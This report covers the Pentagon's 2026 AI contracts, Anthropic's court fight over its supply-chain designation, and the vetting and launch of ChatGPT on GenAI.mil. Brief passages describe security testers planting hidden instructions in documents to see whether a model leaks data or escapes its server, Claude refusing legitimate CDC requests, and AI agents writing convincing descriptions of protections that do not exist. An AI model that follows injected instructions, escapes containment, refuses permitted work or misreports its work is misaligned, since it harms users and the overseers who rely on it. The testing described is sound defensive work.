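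Amodei criticized the contract in an internal memo that later leaked to The Information. He called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as "just straight up lies". He was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the business to a competitor.

OpenAI replied that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It argued that other companies had loosened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. It also said that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes to them would not widen what the Pentagon could do. The published extracts only partly support this last claim. They give a date for the weapons directive, 25 January 2023, but elsewhere refer to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives"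 without a date. The rest of the contract may be clearer.

OpenAI said it had also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI lab the same terms. Eight companies, including OpenAI, later signed agreements for classified networks, but it is unclear whether all of them got the terms OpenAI got in February. By then, "OpenAI's Pentagon deal" could refer to the 2025 prototype contract, the GenAI.mil agreement, the February agreement for classified networks, or the later announcement about the eight companies.

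### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two court challenges on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different supply-chain laws against it. Lawfare, a legal news site, explained that challenges under one of those laws must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Lin in California.

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, calling the measures "illegal and baseless". The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, not an open argument about contract terms.

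Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it and cannot see what the Pentagon's users type. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before anybody uses it for operations. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same.

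The remaining question was whether the government could trust Anthropic. Michael had written in the memo that the risk grew when the company began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The process was also poor. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered milder measures. Michael's "very close" email further weakened the government's case, because an official who thought a company was a saboteur would be unlikely to hurry to sign a contract with it.

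The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, declined in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law.

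The rulings concern different laws, so both can formally stand, but they are hard to reconcile. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage and found none, while the appeals judges treated weighing the risks of new technology as Hegseth's job. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a tech trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened what could count as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

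Michael said in early September that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The designation before the D.C. Circuit had never been suspended, so this was not defiance of Lin, though it may have sounded like it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against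 the March injunction was on hold in August, and the government was expected to fight the August ruling as well, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). There was no public sign of a settlement by early December.

It is also unclear how far the Pentagon has got in removing Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued before Lin that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. Lin cited news reports from April that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model offered for cyber defense.

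Even if Anthropic won completely in both courts, it would still need a contract with the Pentagon to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The lawsuits challenge the penalty, but Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers, and Anthropic never disputed that.

### What a safeguard can restrain

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording and argued that technical safeguards would protect its red lines. A case from 2025 gives some idea of how much such safeguards can do. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Built-in safeguards can therefore block requests, including legitimate work by a government health agency, and a supplier may then loosen them for a customer with a good reason to ask.

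They are much worse at stopping a harmful project made up of ordinary requests. Suppose an analyst gives a model two lists of names and asks which people appear on both. A training office checking who has missed a course might send almost the same request as someone identifying people who attended two protests. The model has no information about where the lists came from, what legal authority the analyst has or what will happen to the people on them. A classifier that follows an account over time might detect a pattern, and an engineer with a security clearance could ask questions. OpenAI's case is therefore stronger for its classified agreement, which has both, than for a model on its own.

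The published extracts do not settle who would prevail if OpenAI objected to a use that the Pentagon's lawyers considered legal. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safeguards, while the Pentagon says it may use the system for all lawful purposes and that no company gets a veto. OpenAI can probably block plainly illegal requests and misuse by individual staff with little resistance. Blocking a lawful program that the department wants would restart the argument that Anthropic had, and OpenAI would have less contract language to support its position.

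Anthropic's approach also had a serious weakness, because its limits were only written rules that it could not enforce technically, and it could not see whether the Pentagon was following them. The Pentagon's version of Claude scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores. OpenAI's criticism of companies for relying on usage policies therefore had some merit.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic partly out of fear that the company might interfere with a model in use, which Anthropic apparently could not do. Yet it then signed with OpenAI, which says it can run and update classifiers on the deployed system.

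OpenAI's main technical answer to concerns about weapons is to run its models only in the cloud. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Cloud-only deployment is an obstacle for a drone that has lost its connection, but less of one for a weapon that stays connected and takes instructions from a distant server. OpenAI's contract has a separate clause on directing autonomous weapons, which suggests that cloud-only deployment was not enough by itself.

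Much of the restraint therefore comes from law and policy, some of which is easier to change than the rest. Only Congress can amend the surveillance statutes, and no defense secretary can change the Fourth Amendment, but the Pentagon can revise its own directive on autonomous weapons. The date in OpenAI's contract is valuable if it works as the company says, because without something like it, "all lawful uses" means whatever the law and the department's rules allow at the time.

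### The terms for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

Much less is public about the GenAI.mil agreement. In its February announcement, OpenAI promised safeguards "supporting all lawful uses" but mentioned no red lines. When the product became available, Joe Larson, who runs OpenAI's government business, told Nextgov that it came with "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes decisions". This resembles the third red line in the classified agreement, but Larson's statement to the press is not part of a contract.

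Neither side has published the contract. It is not known which of its usual rules OpenAI dropped, or whether its three red lines apply on the portal. OpenAI also has not said whether it runs its own classifiers there or whether its staff can review suspicious requests. Its classified agreement excludes the NSA, but GenAI.mil is for the whole department, and OpenAI has not said whether NSA employees may use ChatGPT there.

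Officials say they do not want the portal's models used for combat, and an office chatbot is unlikely to be used to control a weapon. Surveillance is the more realistic concern, because cross-checking lists of people is the kind of task staff give a chatbot. The most concrete published rule against such use is probably the Marine Corps' January ban on entering personally identifiable information, which does not cover the other services.

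## June 2026: what OpenAI said about an early July launch

OpenAI gave no launch date when it announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil in February. On 16 June, Mohammed Husain, OpenAI's strategic delivery lead for cyber, seemed to give one at the Defense One Tech Summit in Arlington, Virginia. Most of what the public knew about the timing that summer came from a sentence or two he said there.

### Husain's words and the reporters' words

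Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* gives the fullest account. Husain told Nextgov, "I think we're going live extremely soon," and said the company was excited to make "a broader announcement about that in early July". He also expected a debut in "the coming weeks". Neither Nextgov nor its sister publication Defense One quoted him further on the timing.

In the quotation, "early July" is the date of the announcement, but the reporters treated it as the date of the opening. Nextgov wrote that OpenAI was "poised in early July to unveil" ChatGPT on the portal, Defense One wrote that the company would bring it there in early July, and both used the date in their headlines. The quotation would also fit a quiet opening in late June with publicity to follow, though the reporters' reading was natural because companies tend to announce a product when people can start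 using it, and Husain may have said more on stage than they quoted. The two articles share most of their text, so they don't independently confirm the date.

The statement was a weak promise. It began with "I think", and it came from someone whose job was delivering cyber work, not from the head of OpenAI's government business. OpenAI also needed the Pentagon's authorization to open ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. According to Nextgov, Husain said OpenAI was still working closely with the CDAO on the launch. No Pentagon official confirmed the date in either article.

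Husain was forecasting a decision that was partly someone else's, but it was still a bad forecast. ChatGPT opened 76 days later, on 31 August, which is too long to count as "extremely soon". It is fair to call this a missed date, though calling it a broken promise would be too strong.

Later coverage was in some ways more careful. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform* kept early July as the start of access but added that it was "pending certification" for controlled unclassified information and Impact Level 5. The reporters at the summit had written only that ChatGPT would be certified, which left open whether it already was. Digital Watch may just have read that future tense cautiously, but its readers had some warning that the date could slip. When ChatGPT became available on the platform, Nextgov recalled that an OpenAI official had "believed" it would be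 deployed in early July, which is closer to what Husain said than Nextgov's June headline was.

### "The latest model available"

Defense One called ChatGPT "the latest model available" in a subheading, referring to sensitive but unclassified work on GenAI.mil. "Latest" means the newest addition to the platform, not necessarily OpenAI's newest model. Husain did not name a model in the published quotations.

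This was easy to misread because both articles also described "ChatGPT 5.4" as OpenAI's latest model. ChatGPT is the product, and GPT-5.4 is one of the models that write its answers. GPT-5.4 was also no longer the latest model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had added GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to its Bedrock service on 1 June. AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as "the most capable model from OpenAI".

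Two days later AWS (2026) announced GPT-5.4 for government customers and called it "OpenAI's most capable frontier model for professional work". A reporter who read only that announcement could easily have concluded that GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's best model.

The distinction between a new product and a new model matters for Hegseth's January order, which measured the Pentagon's speed from a model's public release. ChatGPT could be the newest product on the portal and still run on an older model than OpenAI's latest.

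### What staff could use that day

The best evidence suggests that Google was the only company with models on GenAI.mil on 16 June. The Pentagon had made Gemini 3.1 Pro generally available in late April, after staff had used a preview version for several weeks, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Salcedo (2026), in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, reported that the Pentagon was adding a second model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, at the same time. Staff also had Google's Agent Designer, which lets people who cannot program create an agent for a task by describing it in ordinary language.

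Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, was pleased that GenAI.mil users were getting Gemini 3.1 Pro "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers. Dahut credited Google's decision to offer the government its commercial cloud, kept separate by software, instead of building separate data centers. Dahut said this lets Google get its software accredited faster than its competitors. Eight weeks was nearly twice the 30 days that Hegseth had asked for, even though Google was already on the portal, which OpenAI had yet to join.

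Some outlets reported too early that ChatGPT and Grok were on the portal. The Next Web did so on 15 June, the day before Husain spoke, in an article about Michael's speech at the Hudson Institute the previous Friday. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, which covered the same speech, treated the two products as planned additions.

The Next Web also wrongly described Gemini's arrival as a turning point after a slow start for the portal, when Gemini had been there from the first day. Michael's quoted remarks don't support the article's claim about ChatGPT and Grok, so it may have come from the confused coverage in February.

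Husain's statement is enough to show that staff had not been using ChatGPT on GenAI.mil since the winter, because an OpenAI official would hardly tell a conference that a product already in use was "going live extremely soon". The headline of Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, indicates that the Pentagon was still planning to add models on 2 July.

The evidence on Grok is slightly less direct, because its makers said little publicly. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* noted in April that no report had yet confirmed Grok's inclusion. On 31 August Nextgov wrote that the Pentagon had announced no formal deployment since signing its agreement with xAI in December. The accounts from DefenseScoop and Lopez, which date both additions to that day, deserve more weight than the early reports, partly because the additions were their main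 subject and not background to another story. A few testers may have had earlier access to either product, but an ordinary employee who logged in on 16 June would have found Gemini.

### GAMECHANGER moves to the portal

The CDAO was also moving one of its own tools to GenAI.mil that month. Staff use GAMECHANGER, a search engine, to find the rules on a subject in more than 50,000 defense policy documents. It had been on the War Data Platform, one of the department's systems for sharing and analyzing data. On 23 June the CDAO (2026) announced that GAMECHANGER's policy search would move to GenAI.mil on 26 June, when support for the old application would end.

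Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, argued that more people would find the tool and see notices about changes to it because the portal was open to all department employees. The CDAO also said that GAMECHANGER often cuts research time from months to hours, but gave no example or measurement.

The move could help with the December complaint that Gemini relied too heavily on web pages. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can still misread a regulation or use one that has since been replaced.

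The CDAO closed the old application on 26 June as planned, but the replacement was not finished. It had first announced that users would be able to search policy through GenAI.mil from that day. In a second version of the announcement, issued on 26 June, it promised only "beta access", with the full capability expected "later in the summer". The schedule had slipped within three days, although the project was much simpler than launching ChatGPT and was run by the office that controlled the portal. Coming ten days after Husain's statement, the delay was a modest hint that summer dates for GenAI.mil might slip.

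The second announcement also said that the CDAO was adding GAMECHANGER's data to the portal's AI platforms, "starting with Gemini Enterprise". That wording is consistent with Gemini being on the portal and other products being expected, but it does not establish whether ChatGPT would get the same data.

### How other federal staff got OpenAI's models

Husain was talking about the Pentagon's main portal, but federal agencies had been using ChatGPT since at least January 2025, according to both reports from the summit. That month OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, a version that agencies could run in their own Microsoft cloud accounts. This gave an agency more control over where its data went than the public website did, but the agency had to set up the service and get it approved.

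A cheaper option followed in August 2025, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, agreed on a discount with OpenAI under the GSA's OneGov program. PYMNTS's *Google Offers Gemini to Government Workers for 47 Cents* gave the price as $1 per agency for the first year. Anthropic offered the same price and Google undercut both, so the companies were plainly trying to win customers rather than earn revenue.

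Amazon's cloud was the newest channel. Bedrock is an Amazon service that lets customers connect their own software to models from several companies and pay Amazon for the use. One of the places it runs is GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for government agencies and regulated businesses. The June reports described GPT-5.4 as available to the federal workforce on Bedrock and GovCloud, as if these were two separate places to use it.

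According to InfoQ (2026), GPT-5.5 was available only in Amazon's Ohio region, while GPT-5.4 was available in Ohio, Oregon and, from 3 June, GovCloud's western region. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used GPT-5.5 on Bedrock, so an agency that had to keep its work inside GovCloud presumably could not use Codex through Bedrock. Amazon promised government customers that their data would stay inside GovCloud and never be used to train models.

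An agency still had to build or buy an application that sent requests to the model before its employees could use it, whereas ChatGPT on GenAI.mil would be ready to use for anyone with a common access card. But new models could arrive quickly through Amazon's channel. GPT-5.4 reached GovCloud two days after its general release on Bedrock, and GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna followed on 24 August, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). ChatGPT opened on GenAI.mil a week later.

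The Pentagon also had its own indirect access to OpenAI's technology, through tools such as the Army's chatbot workspace. The early July launch would therefore mainly change who in the military could use OpenAI's models at work and how easily.

### Token efficiency

Husain spent part of the appearance discussing cost. "These models consume a ton of tokens," Husain said, adding that the most valuable work would take even more. AI companies usually charge for tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Husain expected government customers to want both more tokens and better "token efficiency", by which Husain meant the cost of completing a task more than the speed of the model.

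A low price per token does not guarantee a cheap result. A model may use many tokens on each attempt, or fail so often that people have to run it again. If users repeat failed attempts until one works, the average cost is:

cost per finished task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

Dividing by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. If half of all attempts succeed, 100 attempts produce 50 finished tasks, so each finished task costs as much as two attempts. The figures below are invented for illustration and are not OpenAI's prices or results.

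| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 500,000 | 120,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per finished task | $2.00 | $1.33 |

Model B costs five times as much as Model A per token and more per attempt, but a third less per finished task. This result depends heavily on the success rates. If Model A succeeded 75% of the time, the two would cost the same per finished task, and above that Model A would be cheaper.

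For office work, the formula omits the employee's time, which is often the largest cost. If checking each attempt takes an employee ten minutes, at a cost of $10, a finished task costs $22.00 with Model A and about $12.44 with Model B, and the price of tokens hardly matters. The formula also works only if someone notices every failure and each new attempt has an independent chance of success. But a model that lacks the right regulation may fail every time, and an error that nobody catches is counted as a success.

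Husain had a commercial reason to prefer this measure, since it favors a company that sells capable models at high prices. It is still a better way to compare models than the price list, provided that a buyer such as a Pentagon office measures the success rate on its own work instead of relying on the supplier's advertising.

Husain also told the summit that agencies wanted more computing power, from several cloud companies and on their own premises. Michael had made a similar point at the Hudson Institute. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was requesting close to $30 billion for fiscal 2027 to build AI supercomputers and modernize the computing behind them. Michael's argument for specialized facilities was mainly about secret and top secret work, so the request is not a measure of what an unclassified chatbot costs to run.

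### Who pays for GenAI.mil

Public accounts of GenAI.mil mention no charge to staff or their units, whereas units using the Army's chatbot workspace had to supply tokens. Officers will probably ask fewer questions if each one comes out of their unit's budget, so central payment may help explain why people were willing to try GenAI.mil.

For Gemini, at least the opening price is public. GSA (2025) announced that each agency would pay 47 cents for Google's AI tools through 2026. TBPN Digest's *Under Secretary Emil Michael* (2025), a summary of an interview on the day GenAI.mil opened, gives 47 cents as the price per user. The GSA's version is more reliable, because the summary also places Gemini on classified networks, while Michael himself has said that it launched on unclassified ones. Even at 47 cents per user, access for three million people would cost only about $1.4 million.

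According to the same summary, Michael saw the deal as a way for Google to win customers and learn what they would use AI for, and he expected the Pentagon to pay market rates over time. Until then, staff could use Gemini without anyone having to budget for tokens. The expected move to market rates is plausible, whatever errors the summary contains elsewhere, because no company could supply a workforce of three million at 47 cents indefinitely.

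The price of ChatGPT on the portal is not public. OpenAI's $1 offer to agencies covered a first year that began in August 2025, so on its original terms it would have ended at about the time ChatGPT opened on GenAI.mil. OpenAI and the Pentagon have not said whether that offer, the 2025 prototype contract or another agreement covers the service. GovCIO Media reported that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes "continued support for the GenAI.mil platform" among the purposes of its AI funding, which suggests that at least some of the money comes from a central budget.

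The answer will matter more if the Pentagon starts paying by the token. OpenAI was already moving that way with Codex on Bedrock, where customers pay by the token instead of by the user. If a million staff each finished one task every working day at Model B's invented cost of $1.33 per task, the Pentagon would owe roughly $330 million a year, well above the $200 million ceiling of OpenAI's 2025 contract. Most emails and memos need far fewer than 120,000 tokens, so the real cost would probably be much lower. But Google's 47-cent offer lasts only until the end of 2026, and the Pentagon has not published what it will pay after that.

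## July and August 2026: the missed date and the security work

ChatGPT did not launch on GenAI.mil in early July, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon seems to have publicly explained why that summer. The closest thing to an official update came on 30 June, when Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, spoke at an Amazon conference in Washington. He said the department was looking forward to "getting new models on to GenAI.mil" and was considering higher classification levels for the portal, as Edwards reported in *Cameron Stanley* (2026). In the published remarks, he gave no date and did not name ChatGPT, which was a poor sign for a launch supposedly days away, though officials often save such news for a press release.

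On 6 July Edwards still expected ChatGPT that month, but the target had loosened from "early July" to "July". Three weeks after Stanley's speech, an Air Force captain from the CDAO was at Pearl Harbor teaching sailors to build AI agents, according to a photo caption in Nextgov. They were presumably using Google's tools, since Gemini was the only product on the portal.

### How long it took

The length of the wait depends on where one starts counting.

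| Product | Starting point | Opening | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's first Pentagon contract, 16 June 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 441 days |
| ChatGPT | Announcement for GenAI.mil, 9 February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 203 days |
| ChatGPT | Husain's statement, 16 June 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 76 days |
| Grok | Agreement for GenAI.mil, 22 December 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 252 days |
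| Gemini | CDAO award to Google, July 2025 | 9 December 2025 | About five months |

The 203 days are the best measure of the work on ChatGPT Mil, because Nextgov reported that the work began in February. In its launch release, the Department of War traces the partnership to 2025. Counting from then would more than double the wait, but the 2025 contract was for prototypes and did not mention the portal. The length of Grok's wait also depends on the starting date. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* (2026) says Grok opened more than a year after a contract, but the agreement to bring it to GenAI.mil was about eight months old.

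ChatGPT was about eight weeks late by the date OpenAI's official had given. Grok missed Hegseth's January date by seven months.

The comparison makes Gemini look faster than it was. Gemini opened on the same day as the portal, and the Department of War announced then that the tools there were already certified at Impact Level 5. Google had done its security work before the launch was public knowledge, so if it missed any dates, they were not public. The five months in the table are only a rough guide, because Google's July 2025 award, like OpenAI's, was for prototypes.

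ChatGPT Mil also missed the 30-day target in the AI Acceleration Strategy, which covers the age of the models, not the time it takes to add a company. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that the service was running version 5.4 when it opened, with GPT-5.6 Terra to follow soon. Amazon had made GPT-5.4 generally available on 1 June, so the model had been public for at least 91 days by then. Hegseth had written in his January memo that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

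The Pentagon should know how the time was spent, because Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to measure how quickly it deployed each of the seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil. The figures go to the department's technology chief every month, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The Department of War memo also lists the deputy secretary as a recipient, but it does not require the CDAO to publish anything.

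### No published reason

When ChatGPT opened, the Pentagon's release did not mention the delay. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon spoke to Nextgov anonymously before the announcement, and its article mentions the July forecast but does not explain why it was missed. An official told DefenseScoop that the department was "moving at wartime speed", although two products arrived behind schedule that day.

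Nextgov reported that the launch followed "months of security testing", which helps explain why an agreement from February produced nothing usable in the spring. The testing does not explain the delay after 16 June, because OpenAI presumably knew about it when Husain gave his forecast. The testers may have found something that needed fixing, the final approval may have taken longer than OpenAI expected, or the forecast may have been careless. No public evidence favors one of these explanations over the others.

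The Pentagon probably decided to launch the two products together. The companies had different software and their agreements were seven weeks apart, so they would be unlikely to finish on the same Monday by chance. It is unknown whether either product was ready earlier and was held back for the other.

### From a commercial model to Impact Level 5

DISA, the Pentagon's computing agency, describes the usual route to clearance in its slides *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024). The Pentagon has not published the record for ChatGPT Mil, so some steps may have gone differently.

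The work starts with setting up a separate environment, because controlled unclassified information (CUI) cannot go on a commercial model. A former defense official involved in testing models for GenAI.mil told Nextgov that the preparation was "arduous". The official said the builders have to find enough computing power, keep track of users and their different security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask it.

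A company can build on the security clearance its cloud provider already has. OpenAI's February announcement placed ChatGPT in an authorized government cloud, so the underlying cloud was already cleared. AWS, for example, tells customers of its government cloud that their applications inherit the compliance of its AI services, which lets them reuse part of the security file. Whatever the company adds to the cloud still has to be reviewed. OpenAI did not name its cloud provider in the announcement, and AWS is only an example here.

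Next comes DISA's assessment. A company cannot simply apply for one, because a part of the Defense Department that wants the service has to sponsor it. For ChatGPT Mil the sponsor was presumably the CDAO. The main steps are:

1. The sponsor sends a request, and DISA meets the sponsor and the company to agree on the best route. If the service already has an authorization from FedRAMP, the government-wide program for assessing cloud services, DISA can build on it.
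2. The company submits a security plan and a description of how the system fits together. DISA checks that the file is complete enough to start.
3. An independent assessor tests the system according to a plan that DISA and the sponsor have approved.
4. A joint team from DISA, the sponsor, the company and the assessor goes through the results, with weekly meetings. The company fixes problems, and the assessor tests again. Whatever remains goes into a list of planned repairs.
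5. DISA drafts a recommendation, a working group comments on it, and a DISA official decides whether to sign a provisional authorization.

Staffing and documentation problems can delay the review even if no one finds a serious flaw. The sponsor must lend at least two analysts to the joint team, and DISA warns that analysts with little experience of the process will prolong the review. A security plan that describes the system badly can also add weeks, because the team has to send comments back and wait for a new version.

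A provisional authorization lets a cloud company host the department's work, as Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview* explains. It expires after a set time and may come with conditions.

The former official told Nextgov that DISA builds the environment, while the NSA looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. A model that can only return text to a chat window has few ways out, but each tool that lets it search, open files or run code adds another by connecting it to something else. A tester might hide an instruction in a document, ask the model to summarize the document, and see whether the model sends data somewhere it shouldn't.

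This part comes from one anonymous person, who was describing how such models are prepared in general and may have left before the work on ChatGPT. It also doesn't fully match DISA's published process, in which the company builds the service and DISA checks it, and the slides show no separate NSA review. The Pentagon may have added the extra check for advanced AI models. That would be sensible, because the standard process predates concerns about a chatbot escaping from its server.

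After that, the organization that will use the service needs its own authorization to operate. An official in the relevant part of the department grants it, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with Security Requirements When Using Commercial Cloud*. DISA decides whether the cloud service is secure enough to hold military data, while this official decides whether the risk is acceptable for a particular system and mission. The official can ask for more tests or restrict how people use the service.

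The service also needs permission to connect to the military network through a guarded gateway. DISA can issue a temporary authorization so that this work begins before the final decision.

After clearance, the company has to scan for flaws every month, fix them within 30, 90 or 180 days, and undergo a full assessment every year. DISA can revoke the authorization if the company falls short. Somebody also has to watch for attacks while the service is running. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2024) allows a specialist security provider, another part of the department or a commercial company to do this.

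Estimates of how long this takes vary widely. According to an old, undated ExecutiveGov article, DISA estimates that its cloud assessment takes about three months. Stanley put the maximum for an authorization to operate at two years. Both figures can be right, since DISA's assessment is only part of the work and Stanley was describing the slow cases. ChatGPT's 203 days fall between the two, so its launch was not unusually slow for the Pentagon, though it was later than OpenAI had forecast.

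### What the review tests

Most of the review is about who can reach the data. Users must log in with department-issued credentials. DISA also looks at which company employees can manage the servers and how the management systems connect to the company's corporate network. The service would be much less safe if an intruder could enter it through an employee's office laptop.

DISA also has rules for separating military data from other customers' data, monitoring what users do, reporting incidents and controlling later changes to the system. Assessors run automated scans for known flaws and try to break into the system themselves. The resulting report contains the scan data, the results of the break-in attempts and a table of the remaining risks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Are the DoD Cloud Computing Security Assessment Requirements?*.

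DISA sorts flaws into three categories. Exploiting a category I flaw will directly and immediately compromise the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the data. Exploiting a category II flaw could have the same result, and a category III flaw weakens the protections against such a compromise.

"Integrity" here means that nobody has altered the data without permission, not that the model's answers are true. Suppose a supply officer uploads a table and asks how many days of spare tires a unit has left. The table lists 14, but the model's answer is 40. The right person logged in, the file stayed in the right place, and the system recorded the request correctly. A security assessor would have nothing to report, even though the wrong answer could lead the unit to run out of tires.

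The review also does not establish whether a model gives sound advice on a budget or a training plan. Gemini had the same certification when the portal opened, but the tool still reminded users to double-check everything it produced, according to an article from Joint Base San Antonio.

Other parts of the department's buying process may test some of this. In his January memo, Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a main criterion for purchases. His stated concern was ideological tuning that stops a model from answering truthfully. A model could do well on such benchmarks and still misread a table. It is unclear whether the CDAO finished them in time to use them on ChatGPT.

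### Attempts to speed up authorization

Stanley complained to the Amazon conference that when an authorization takes two years, software and AI models are out of date before they reach users, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. The department was therefore testing AI agents that carry out compliance tasks and write the required documents. Stanley thought generative AI could do much of this, so that people would not have to "type out massive pages of documents every time".

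Writing security files is a reasonable job for a language model because the files are long and repetitive, and much of the text describes protections that hundreds of other systems also use. But an agent that writes faster can shorten only the writing, not the testing, the repairs, or the wait for people to make decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that documents account for 40% of a two-year authorization and that agents eliminate nine-tenths of that time. The whole process would still take more than 15 months.

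Meeting Hegseth's 30-day target would therefore take more than faster paperwork. Reusing existing authorizations would probably help more, because it removes whole steps. Once ChatGPT Mil is cleared, replacing GPT-5.4 with a newer model should be a change to an approved system rather than a new application. Even that seems to take time, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the portal eight weeks after commercial customers got it.

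The White House has also pushed for speed. According to Small Wars Journal, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, orders a 120-day review of purchasing so that several AI suppliers can join quickly and national security agencies get models closer to the public versions. The review might help with the next supplier, but it would have done little for ChatGPT, which took 203 days to get onto the portal after OpenAI and the Pentagon announced their partnership.

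There is a good case for hurrying the review. Staff who cannot get an approved tool may be tempted to paste sensitive text into a public one, and older models tend to make more mistakes. When two offices check the same cloud service for the same flaws, the second review may add months without improving security.

The case against is strongest for mistakes that a later fix can't undo, such as letting a competitor read a contractor's bid. The Pentagon built ChatGPT Mil to serve more than three million people, so a single error in how it separates users could expose material from every branch of the military.

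Automating the paperwork could also hide missing protections. A person who writes a security plan has to find out how the system works, and sometimes discovers that a protection is missing. An agent may write a fluent description of the missing protection anyway. DISA expects the joint team to look for convincing evidence that each protection exists, which should catch this if the evidence comes from actual tests. This check becomes much weaker if agents also start to write the evidence and other agents review it.

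Stanley described the CDAO's approach as getting a product to 80%, putting it in front of users, finding out what is broken and fixing it. This is ordinary practice for software features, and ChatGPT Mil opened with some features still to come. But it is a bad rule for security flaws, particularly those in DISA's category I, because an attacker might find them first. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could probably waive much of DISA's guidance, but it is not known whether the board waived anything for ChatGPT.

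## 31 August 2026: what ChatGPT Mil offers

The Pentagon announced ChatGPT Mil in a three-paragraph release and published a similar one for Grok the same day. For ChatGPT Mil, it promised "a familiar commercial experience" for "document-heavy unclassified work" in planning, policy, logistics and administration. It listed four functions (chat, files, projects and custom GPTs) and said others would follow, without naming them. Most of the remaining detail comes from unnamed people at OpenAI and the Pentagon who spoke to reporters.

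People who use ChatGPT at home have less reason to paste work into the home version if the office version looks much the same. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned in June that unauthorized "shadow AI" tools could leak data.

### The functions

In chat, the basic feature, the user types a request, reads the answer and asks for changes, such as a shorter version or a table of the dates. The user can also attach files for the model to summarize, compare or rewrite. This matters because the model has no information about a unit's own records until somebody supplies them.

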